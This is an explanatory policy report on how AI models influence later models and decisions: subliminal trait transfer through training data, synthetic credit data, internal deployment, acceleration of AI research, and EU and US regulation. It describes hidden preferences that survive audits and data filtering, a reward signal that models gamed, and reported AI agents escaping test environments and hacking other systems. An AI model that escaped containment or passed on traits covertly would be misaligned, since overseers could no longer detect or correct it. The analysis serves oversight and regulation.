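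Feng and colleagues have since corrected part of that account. With about 26,000 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named cats as its favourite 87% of the time, while a fully retrained one did so 3% of the time. Full retraining needed far more data to pass on the preference. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also observed transfer in a small, fully retrained model. Calling the effect an artifact is therefore too dismissive, but Nief and colleagues were right that it is sensitive to training choices. The same dataset can change one student a lot and another hardly at all, so its supplier can't say how risky it is without knowing how the buyer will train on it.

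Tang and colleagues also tested how much teacher and student need to have in common. For their small Pythia models trained on numbers, the table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and how much the probability of naming that animal typically rose in those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in those students |
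|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point matters a lot but isn't necessary. It gave no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, a common way to train smaller models. Ordinary prose can also transmit preferences. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that two of five traits transferred strongly through faithful paraphrases. Feng and colleagues describe other work in which filtered prose transmitted preferences between different models, but people and AI judges could often find traces of the preference by reading it.

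There is no agreed explanation for how a student model picks up its teacher's traits from numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the teacher's instruction shifts its internal activity in one direction, and that the student learns a similar shift from the numbers. They could partly predict which traits would transfer. For four animals, adding the shift directly to the model didn't change its preferences, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals either. Hadley and Gultepe think the signal depends on accidental connections inside the model, because adding the same random noise to teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. The two accounts are compatible, since a shift towards owls could have accidental side effects on the numbers the teacher writes.

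Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, argues that traits pass from a teacher model to a student model by different routes, and that the route affects whether they can be detected. In one test, Madl removed a commercial name from the training signal, but the student's probability of producing it still rose to 0.40 on average, because related words carried the preference. A scan of the finished model can detect that kind of change. A tendency to agree with users also passed to the student, at about 63% of its strength in the teacher, but none of Madl's four audits detected it.

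### Filters, labels and grades

The evidence is thinner for the other three roles. For filtering, Feng and colleagues searched an existing dataset for the examples that a biased instruction best explains. Student models trained on those examples could acquire the bias, even though the filtering model had written none of them. Ordinary quality filters don't search for such examples, so this is better evidence of what a malicious filter could do than of what usually happens.

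*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tested labelling by having a judge model choose between pairs of replies. A judge given only a biased instruction had no clear effect, but a judge trained to have the bias passed on some of it.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), student models wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a judge model with a favourite animal scored each list. The scores alone changed the students' preferences in 17 of 48 set-ups at the usual statistical threshold. The effects were small. In an example Kim and Choi give to show the scale, the relative likelihood of two animals' names changes by about 7%.

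### Model collapse and the value of real data

Model collapse is a different problem, in which rare cases gradually disappear as models train on other models' output. Shumailov and colleagues described it in *Nature* in 2024. Suppose 1% of loan applicants are beekeepers, and each new generator learns from 100 applicants produced by the previous one. Even if the first generator produces beekeepers at the correct 1% rate, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that its 100 applicants include none. The next generator would then have no examples of beekeepers to learn from and would be unlikely to produce any.

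The usual reply is that developers don't throw their real data away. Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that, in a simple regression model, the error after *n* generations is *n* times the original if each synthetic dataset replaces the last. If developers keep the real data and add each synthetic dataset to it, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the original. Shumailov and colleagues also found a much milder decline when they kept a tenth of the original data.

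Including real data in training works well against model collapse, provided the data include the rare cases. It works less well against subliminal learning, which can occur in a single generation of training and adds a trait to the new model rather than losing rare cases. Real data would probably dilute a hidden preference, but the argument about accumulated error doesn't show by how much.

### OpenAI's goblins

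In the clearest case in released models, OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) investigates why. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality later accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

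OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures to a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the signal tended to favour answers with creature words over answers to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to answers outside the Nerdy style. OpenAI attributes this to generalisation during training, reinforced by the reuse of model outputs as training examples. It found many mentions of goblins in the examples used for GPT-5.5. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so its coding tool's instructions tell the model to avoid mentioning goblins.

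The goblin case shows that a small fault in grading can affect several released models before the developer understands it. OpenAI doesn't say whether another model produced the reward, and it didn't measure how much the reused outputs contributed. This wasn't subliminal learning, because anyone could find the goblins by searching for the word, but a search might not reveal a bias against one group of borrowers.

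### A credit model trained on synthetic applicants

Suppose a bank is building a model to score self-employed loan applicants but has only 500 of their files. It gives a few dozen of the files to a general-purpose language model, which generates 9,500 fictional ones. The bank then trains its scoring model on all 10,000.

Credit scoring is high-risk, so Article 10 of the AI Act applies to the bank as the system's provider. The system's training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The bank must also address the data's origin and preparation, look for gaps, and examine possible biases. The 2024 text of Article 10 mentions synthetic data only as an alternative to consider before using sensitive personal data to detect bias.

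The language model that generated the fictional applicants is probably not high-risk. It doesn't assess anyone's creditworthiness, and generating data isn't a listed high-risk use. The European Commission's draft rule on joint outputs probably doesn't apply either, because the generator finishes producing data before the scoring system exists.

Now suppose that 10% of real self-employed borrowers default, but 20% of the invented ones do. Even though the bank kept all 500 real files, the 9,500 invented ones raise the default rate in the combined data to 19.5%. If the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk is above 15%, it could refuse many people it should accept.

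Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, gave four language models between 20 and 100 examples and had them generate thousands of rows. Even mild bias in the examples distorted the generated data. When the researchers planted examples biased against one group, models trained on the generated data treated that group less fairly without becoming less accurate overall. The study covered income, reoffending and health, not credit, but a bank that checked only overall accuracy could miss similar unfairness in its own models. *Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes another fault, in which a generator asked for high-risk borrowers produces only a narrow range of them. This can happen in a single generation of models, so it isn't model collapse.

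Synthetic data can also make lending fairer. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) treats it as a way to make up for having too little data on some groups. *FairFinGAN* (2026) proposes a generator designed to produce fair financial data, but acknowledges concerns that synthetic data can amplify existing bias. Without synthetic data, the bank would have only 500 real files and might serve self-employed people badly, or not at all.

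### What the dataset could reveal

Some faults in the invented applicants are much easier to find than others.

| Fault | What the dataset alone shows | What else the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| No seasonal workers | That they are missing, if someone thinks to look | Figures on real self-employed people |
| Too many defaults | A 20% default rate, with no sign that it is wrong | Repayment records for real borrowers |
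| Bias from the examples in the prompt | Perhaps an odd pattern, but not its cause | The prompt and the examples |
| A hidden preference of the generator | Probably nothing | Tests of the trained model and information about the generator |

The 500 real files would expose the doubled default rate, because they should contain about 50 defaults instead of 100. They are less useful for small groups. If only 20 files are from self-employed women over 60, a true default rate of 10% would produce about two defaults. But a true rate of 20% would also produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time, so the bank couldn't tell which rate was right. Inspection is therefore weakest for the groups with the fewest real files, which most need synthetic data.

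A hidden preference would be harder still to find. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a biased teacher's numbers from those of an unbiased teacher. Given one sequence from each, it would identify the biased one about 53% of the time. Tang and colleagues found that in some small models, the frequencies of the numbers alone carried 40% to 92% of the effect, so comparing whole datasets might sometimes work. But an auditor would need matching data from an unbiased copy of the generator, which the bank is unlikely to have.

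Subliminal learning probably poses little risk to the bank if its scoring model is a conventional statistical one, because such a model shares no starting weights with a language model. The risk is more plausible if the bank adapts a copy of the same language model to read applications, though the experiments described here didn't test credit decisions. Ordinary errors in the invented files are the more immediate concern.

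The best check is to test the scoring model on real applicants whose files were not used to generate the synthetic applicants or to train the model. A test on more synthetic applicants from the same generator would probably repeat the generator's mistakes. Even real repayment records are incomplete, because people the bank refused never had a loan to repay. The bank could narrow this gap by lending to a few of them at random.

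It makes sense for Article 10 to hold the bank responsible, because the bank knows what the scores are for and has the real files. Putting the generator in the high-risk tier would burden a general-purpose tool because of one customer's project. But the bank can't investigate what its supplier won't disclose. Article 10 requires attention to the data's "origin" but doesn't specify whether the vendor's name is enough or whether the bank must also know which model generated the rows and from which examples.

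Article 25 may help, since it requires suppliers of tools and services used in high-risk systems to agree in writing what information they will provide. It isn't clear whether this requirement covers a generator that only supplied training data. The bank could avoid the question by requiring that information as a condition of purchase.

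## Systems used inside AI companies to build later systems

Internal deployment means using an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it. An internally deployed model might write training code, run experiments or grade its successor's answers, so it can affect the company's later products even if no customer ever uses it. A bank that buys synthetic data can ask its supplier how it made the data, but when an AI company uses one of its own models to build the next, it is both supplier and customer, and no outsider has a contract that entitles them to ask how the work was done.

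Suppose a company uses an unreleased model, A, to write the software that grades model B's answers during training. A small mistake in the software gives higher marks to medical answers that leave out a warning. If B later answers a billion questions a day and the mistake spoils one answer in 100,000, B will give 10,000 bad answers a day. Engineers might catch the mistake by reading the code, or testers might catch it by examining B before release. But if A also wrote the release tests, those tests may miss the same mistake, and B may then help to build model C. Traits can also pass from A to B through training data without anyone noticing.

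*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes a much worse fear than missing warnings, which is that AI systems that design and train their successors could improve so quickly that people would no longer understand or control them. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues), a report on a July 2025 workshop about automated AI research, notes that some observers expect full automation, while others see "a mundane extension of existing software tools". If the second group is right, internal coding assistants need little or no more regulation than ordinary software such as spreadsheets.

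### How much AI speeds up AI research

Companies use their models before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. People disagree about how much difference internal models make.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data, and that METR accepts free model access from AI companies but no payment. Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied performance data for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

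METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. On the simplest reading, without that assistance the pace would have risen by only 20%.

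The doubling is a rough figure. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which real research often lacks. Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

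An observer or regulator who looked only at released models could have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the internal models rule this out. He also notes that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

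Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at its own laboratory, although AI is automating some parts of the work. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and Google attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more computing and investment.

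A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug later models. His remark and the report don't strictly conflict. If each advance is harder than the last, AI could do much useful work while the overall pace stayed the same. Still, the October report is better evidence than an interview remark because it had to define what it was measuring.

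*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with AI companies' internal data on how long a task AI can complete with an 80% success rate. The extrapolated task length was 33 times that in OpenAI's data and 41 times that in Google's. This is a good argument against forecasting from benchmarks alone, but a weaker one against acceleration, since a team can speed up a lot by giving AI many short tasks.

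On balance, the evidence suggests that AI is making research at Anthropic noticeably faster, though by an uncertain amount, and other laboratories may differ. None of the evidence measures how often an internal model makes a mistake that ends up in its successor. Google's 88% figure is the share of changes that people help with, so it doesn't show how many faults they catch.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

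Company safety frameworks don't wait for a release. They apply when a model's capabilities, or the pace of research, cross a line the company has drawn. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic can meet its threshold for automated research in two ways:

- It has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.
- It observes or expects progress at twice the baseline pace, so that one year brings what would otherwise take two, and AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

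METR's central estimate is almost exactly on the second line, with a range that extends well below and well above it. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the risk report. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the company hadn't crossed the threshold by then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, read METR's November findings as showing that the company had now crossed it.

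Anthropic's position changed in just over two weeks. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened to it before. On 9 November it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced that the company had met it, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that these last two statements can both be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

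Acting on expectations is sensible because benchmark results come after the research that produced them. But Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic mainly to its own planned measures, such as recording critical development activity, using AI to look for threats from people and AI systems inside the company, and publishing risk reports for external review. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic told investors that it has no plan to let Claude design and build later frontier models entirely by itself without substantial human oversight, even if that becomes technically feasible, according to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews.

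Anthropic judges whether it has crossed the threshold, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the same filings to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. In May, METR (2026) had already found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it drew on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. However, Anthropic let METR publish that criticism, and then declared the threshold met when it could have argued that the evidence was too uncertain.

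Companies also set different thresholds. Pistillo quotes a Google threshold for a model that could replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities at a similar cost, while Anthropic's 2025 policy had one for automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. A model far below all these thresholds could still have written the faulty grading software in the example, because they measure what AI can do for research, not how reliably anyone catches its mistakes.

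### How three laws treat internal use

Use-based risk tiers barely cover AI systems that help build later ones, because writing code and designing experiments aren't on the EU's high-risk list. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal duties generally begin when a company releases a system, and that governments learn about internal use only when companies choose to tell them. Three laws go further by covering the most powerful models regardless of how they are used.

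| Law | Models covered | Wording on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | General-purpose models, presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations | Providers must assess and mitigate risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model |
| California's SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations, if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers must publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of" their models |
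| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed in June 2025 | Mainly models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million to train | To "deploy" includes "to use a frontier model", with exceptions for some training and evaluation |

The EU's wording looks the broadest, but it may not cover a model that the company never sells. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models placed on the market. Recital 97, which helps to interpret those duties, exempts a company's own model when it is used for "purely internal processes" that are "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and don't affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for the next product seems essential to it. A company could argue that customers use the product, not the model behind it, and that its engineers could have written the code themselves, more slowly.

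Pistillo argues that the Act could cover internal deployment unless a company develops and uses the system solely for scientific research, but he treats the question as open. Location also matters because the definition of putting a system into service refers to "own use in the Union". A company that gives staff in its European offices access to an internal model might meet that definition. One that keeps the model in California might not, although the Act could still apply if someone uses the model's output in the EU.

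The duties for covered models are fairly demanding. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show compliance, counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must assess risks throughout a model's life, including before its release, and describe any use of the model in developing or evaluating other models. Those descriptions would give the EU's AI Office at least an outline of which models helped to build others.

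California's law names internal use directly, so it avoids the question of market placement. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law lets the developer write its own methods. It defines catastrophic risk by events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which excludes ordinary faults that pass from one model to the next. For example, missing medical warnings could harm more than 50 people over a year without any single incident of that size.

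New York's legislature began with the widest definition of deployment. The definition excluded using a model to evaluate other frontier models, but its exception for training and development covered only the model itself. Using one model to write another's training code would therefore have counted as deployment, while using it to test the other model would not. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

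### The EU's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The EU may soon test how far its AI rules reach. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says the Commission had earlier reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act's research exclusion exempts such testing.

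The argument has some force, because lawmakers wanted companies to study dangerous behaviour before release, and a company that risks a fine whenever a test goes wrong may test less or keep quiet about the results. On Pistillo's reading, research and testing before internal deployment arguably fall outside the Act.

But he also distinguishes that question from the duties a provider has for a covered model before its public release. If the company later sells the model it was testing, its duty to deal with risks from development should also cover the earlier tests, or the word "development" would add very little to the rule. The exclusion is more convincing for an experimental model that the company never sells or uses. Still, it would be strange if a company whose model broke into someone else's computer could escape scrutiny by showing that it never meant to sell the model. Computer-crime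 and liability laws still apply, but only after the damage has happened.

The incidents also suggest that checks on the final product are not enough. Testing B before its release can reveal many faults that came from A, and a regulator should want those tests whatever rules apply to A. But they cannot prevent harm that A causes while it is still inside the company.

### Regulating capabilities or companies

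Stix and colleagues argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, so oversight that begins at release comes too late. They recommend that companies extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment, with tests beforehand, limits on who may use a system and for what, and continued monitoring, and that they share selected information with governments. This approach depends on what a system can do and how much access it has, so it would cover model A without anyone having to predict which products it will influence.

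In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company as a whole once it meets a trigger such as high spending on AI research. They argue that training compute is a poor guide because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less of it, and that rules on uses would burden the many businesses that apply AI. Much of the risk also depends on how a company behaves, including how it secures its models and what it lets them do internally. Bank regulation is a precedent, since supervisors examine the institution as well as each loan. SB 53 already combines company-based and compute-based triggers by adding a revenue test to its compute threshold.

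Inspectors should probably assess upstream influence across the whole company, because if they examined each system separately, they might never ask who wrote its tests. They could ask the company for a list of the internal models that contributed to each release, and for evidence that people or independent tools had checked the most important contributions.

The largest developers should be able to afford such inspections. Mowshowitz calculates from Anthropic's filing that the company has $131 billion on hand. Delay is a more serious problem. If a company must wait a month for approval before using each new model internally, and AI doubles its pace, it loses what used to be two months of progress, while an unregulated competitor loses nothing. Inspections that run alongside the work would cause much less delay, but might find a serious fault only after the model had been in use for weeks.

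Secrecy is a harder problem. The details that would show whether an internal model is speeding up research are often the ones competitors most want, so Anthropic's explanation for its redactions is plausible, but it doesn't justify withholding those details from everyone. Tax authorities and drug regulators routinely handle trade secrets, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full evidence. But a government office that held such material from several laboratories would be a very attractive target for spies, and would need expensive security and staff whom those laboratories would also want to hire.

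A spending trigger deliberately exempts small firms, which addresses the complaint that only large companies can afford to comply. It also exempts a small firm that builds a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by starting from another developer's published model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore works best for the few companies now at the frontier, and a government that adopted it would still need some capability test for everyone else. The government could, for example, require a short set of dangerous-capability tests before a firm lets a powerful model run unsupervised on its own systems, which would cost a start-up far less than a full inspection.

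## Recording and tracing influence through a pipeline

ChatGPT wrote the stated reasons for cancelling many US humanities grants in 2025, but it probably changed few outcomes. A provenance record shows which systems, data and people contributed to a decision, but not how much each one affected the outcome. Measuring the effect of any one of them requires estimating what would have happened without it, usually with an experiment.

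### Records of what contributed

*Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed recording the path of data through every system and organisation that leads to a decision, and onwards to whatever the decision affects. The record would cover where data came from, who processed it and how, how the systems were configured, and what staff did. An investigator could trace a wrong refusal back to the point where a document dropped out of the pipeline. An office could also trace a known fault forwards to everyone else it affected, much as a food company does when it recalls a batch.

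There are two ways to collect such records. Programmers can add recording code to each application, which captures only what they thought to include. Or the operating system or cloud platform can observe every flow of data, which misses less but produces huge logs that few people can read. Neither captures what an official was thinking. W3C PROV already provides a general format for provenance records, but Singh and colleagues left open how to join records kept by organisations with competing interests.

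Tracing influence is the hardest part because most organisations can't see far along the chain. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call this limit the "accountability horizon". A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those firms deal with, but little beyond that. The chain can also change from one run to the next, since one system's output may determine which service runs after it. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that several companies can each add standing instructions to the same language model, but each sees only its own. If the model's supplier had instructed it to favour recent information, a benefits office using the model would have no way of knowing.

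Outsiders see even less of the pipeline. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses over 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The map can show that a vendor depends on a particular model company, but public documents leave out private deals, and no map of companies can show which output went into which decision.

An AI bill of materials extends the software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components, to AI systems. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of the minimum elements it should contain. These include each model's name, version and producer, a digital fingerprint of its files, the earlier models it was fine-tuned or distilled from, and the flow of data between components and to outside services. The benefits office could learn from such a document that its summarising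 tool runs on another company's model, but nothing about any particular claim.

The G7 list is voluntary, and *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that neither software bills of materials nor AI bills of materials are widely used. It attributes this to low awareness, immature tools and the manual work of keeping them up to date. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act may increase the use of software bills of materials. As the Australian Cyber Security Centre notes, the Act requires makers of products with digital elements to include one in their technical documentation.

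Dataset lineage does the same for training data by recording where the data came from, what generated them and how people changed them. These records are often incomplete. Longpre and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets for a 2024 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70%. The name of the model that generated a dataset is probably recorded no more reliably, though it may matter more than the dataset's visible content, since subliminal learning is strongest between models with the same starting weights. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would require companies to disclose how they use their own AI to build models.

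### One refusal, traced

In the benefits office, a useful log would need only a few entries for each claim.

| Step | What the office records |
|---|---|
| File arrives | List of documents, dates received, scanner software version |
| Sorting | Tool version, queue chosen, time spent waiting |
| Summary | Tool and model versions, instructions, pages supplied, full text of the summary, source given for each sentence |
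| Score | Tool version, inputs, score |
| Decision | Documents the official opened, time spent, outcome, reasons |
| Appeal | New evidence, outcome, step where the error arose |

When the applicant with the missing letter appeals, the log shows that the letter arrived on time and that the summarising tool received its text, but the summary doesn't mention it. So the letter was lost at the summary stage, not in scanning. The score was based on that summary, and the official spent six minutes on the claim without opening the medical file.

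Some of these entries are more reliable than others. The office's own computers can record directly which pages went to the model and which documents the official opened, but the summarising tool supplies the sources for each sentence, and these may be wrong. An official may also open a document without reading it, and one who knows that the system counts opened files may click on each for a second.

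The log helps most when staff search forwards, looking for every other claim where the same version of the tool left a specialist's letter uncited. If they find 300, they can reopen those instead of all 50,000 from that year, and reach people who never appealed. But the log doesn't prove that the summary caused any of these refusals. An official might have refused a claim anyway, for example because the applicant had missed a deadline.

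### Withholding summaries at random

The office could estimate the effect of the summaries by withholding them from a random tenth of its claims for a year. The official would have to read the file for each of those 5,000 claims, and the scoring tool would use only the application form. Because the claims are chosen at random, those with and without summaries should otherwise be alike on average.

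If officials refuse 40% of claims with summaries and 38% without, the best estimate is that summaries add two percentage points to the refusal rate. That would be 1,000 more refusals a year if every claim has a summary, with a 95% confidence interval of about 300 to 1,700.

This estimate depends on officials following the assignment and not pasting the file into a chatbot when the summary is missing. It also depends on the treatment of one claim not affecting another. If officials spend so long on the 5,000 full files that they rush the rest, the resulting mistakes will look like an effect of the summaries when the trial itself caused them. Assigning whole teams or weeks at random would reduce this problem but make the estimate less precise.

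Even a well-run trial would not show which refusals were wrong, so independent experts would have to decide a sample of claims again from the full files. The trial would also miss rare faults. The summarising tool's omissions lead to 200 wrong refusals a year before any later check, or 0.4% of claims, but the trial's margin of error is about 1.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small in the refusal rate, the office would have to withhold summaries from half of all claims for more than nine years.

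Opposite effects can also cancel out. If summaries cause 200 wrong refusals but prevent 200 others by helping officials find buried evidence, the average effect is zero even though 400 people get a different result. A withholding trial is therefore a poor way to find the people the tool harms, though it is a good test of whether the tool changes decisions overall. To learn what happens when a summary is wrong, the office would do better to alter summaries of closed files, which measures the transmission rate directly.

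### Separating the routes

The summary reaches the official in two ways, because she reads it and it also feeds the score. The office could withhold it from either route at random, or from both. The refusal rates might look like this:

| | Score uses the form alone | Score also uses the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Official sees no summary | 38.0% | 39.0% |
| Official sees the summary | 38.5% | 40.0% |

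The summary adds one point through the score alone, half a point through the official's reading alone, and two points when it acts through both. The extra half-point appears only in combination, perhaps because an official who doubts a low score finds nothing in the summary to contradict the score. Measuring differences this small would require a ministry with many offices.

Mediation analysis is meant to separate such routes without randomising each of them. The analyst measures the score as an intermediate step and uses a statistical model to estimate how much of the summary's effect passed through it. This works only if nothing unmeasured influences both the score and the decision. Randomising the summaries doesn't guarantee that, because the scores themselves aren't randomised. For example, a badly completed form may lower an applicant's score and also make a poor impression on the official.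 The analysis would then attribute to the score a refusal that the form caused.

### Influence through training data

When an AI generates training data for another model, the most direct test is to train that model again without the data. The bank that mixed 9,500 synthetic loan applicants with 500 real ones could do this cheaply. The developer of a large language model usually can't, so researchers estimate the result instead. One method, the influence function, which Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017, estimates what would happen if training had left out a single example:

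change in error on a test case ≈ (1/n) gₜᵀ H⁻¹ gₑ

Here n is the number of training examples. The vectors gₜ and gₑ describe how the errors on the test case and on the omitted example change with each of the model's weights, and H describes how the average training error curves around the final weights. A positive result means that leaving the example out would make the model worse on the test case.

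The formula assumes that training ended at the bottom of a smooth valley in the error and that the change is small. The first assumption often fails for large neural networks, and the second fails when a whole dataset is removed. In the bank's data, leaving out one invented applicant would change the overall default rate by less than 0.01 percentage points, but the 9,500 together raise it from 10% to 19.5%. An auditor who ranked the examples one at a time would find none that explained the increase. A hidden preference spread over thousands of number sequences would be just as hard to trace to any single sequence.

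### When fair parts combine unfairly

Testing each tool separately can also mislead an office about fairness. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento (2018) give an example in which half of group A is certain to pass a test and the other half has a 50% chance, while everyone in group B has a 75% chance. Both groups pass 75% of the time on average, so the test looks fair.

If everyone takes the test twice and needs to pass only once, group B's success rate rises to 93.75% and group A's to 87.5%. If people must pass the same test both times, as in a pipeline with two hurdles, group A does better, with 62.5% succeeding compared with 56.25% of group B.

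Dwork and Ilvento regard the first of these gaps as partly a technicality, since a second chance brings individuals closer together. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) describes a worse problem, using the example of a company that hires a team and later promotes its best performer. Two equally able candidates each have a 20% chance of being hired. If hired, the first always joins a team with a star, and the second always joins a team of weaker colleagues. The hiring is fair, and so is each promotion when judged within the team. But the first candidate never gets promoted, while the second has a 20% chance of being hired and then promoted.

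The combined unfairness of stages like these has no general limit, and simple audits of each stage won't reveal it. This supports the EU's draft rule that treats linked tools as one system. But any change to one stage may then require another audit of the whole system. Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest designing the first stage to remain fair under a family of later policies. The vendor of a sorting tool would need a description of how offices may treat each queue, but not the details of every office.

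### Duties and liability along the chain

The EU's AI Act requires companies to pass some information down the chain, mostly from one company to the next. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build on it, and to publish a summary of the model's training content. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. In the benefits office example, the vendor of the summarising tool would receive this documentation, but the office would have no right to it under Article 53.

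Article 25 requires suppliers to a high-risk system to enter written agreements that cover technical access as well as information. It also determines when someone else takes on the provider's duties. According to the European Commission, this happens when they change a system's purpose, put their own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modify one.

Cobbe and colleagues criticised the original proposal because it could make a customer responsible for training and testing it had never controlled, while the company that had done the work faced no duties. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to cooperate and hand over documentation. But a provider can avoid that duty with a single sentence clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

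Article 86 gives a person significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role a high-risk system played and the main elements of the decision. The refused applicant could ask about her score, and an honest answer would probably have to mention that the score used a summary. If the office had only the summarising tool, and the tool was exempt from the high-risk tier, she would have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The article also doesn't specify how an office that kept no log should find what it needs to explain a decision.

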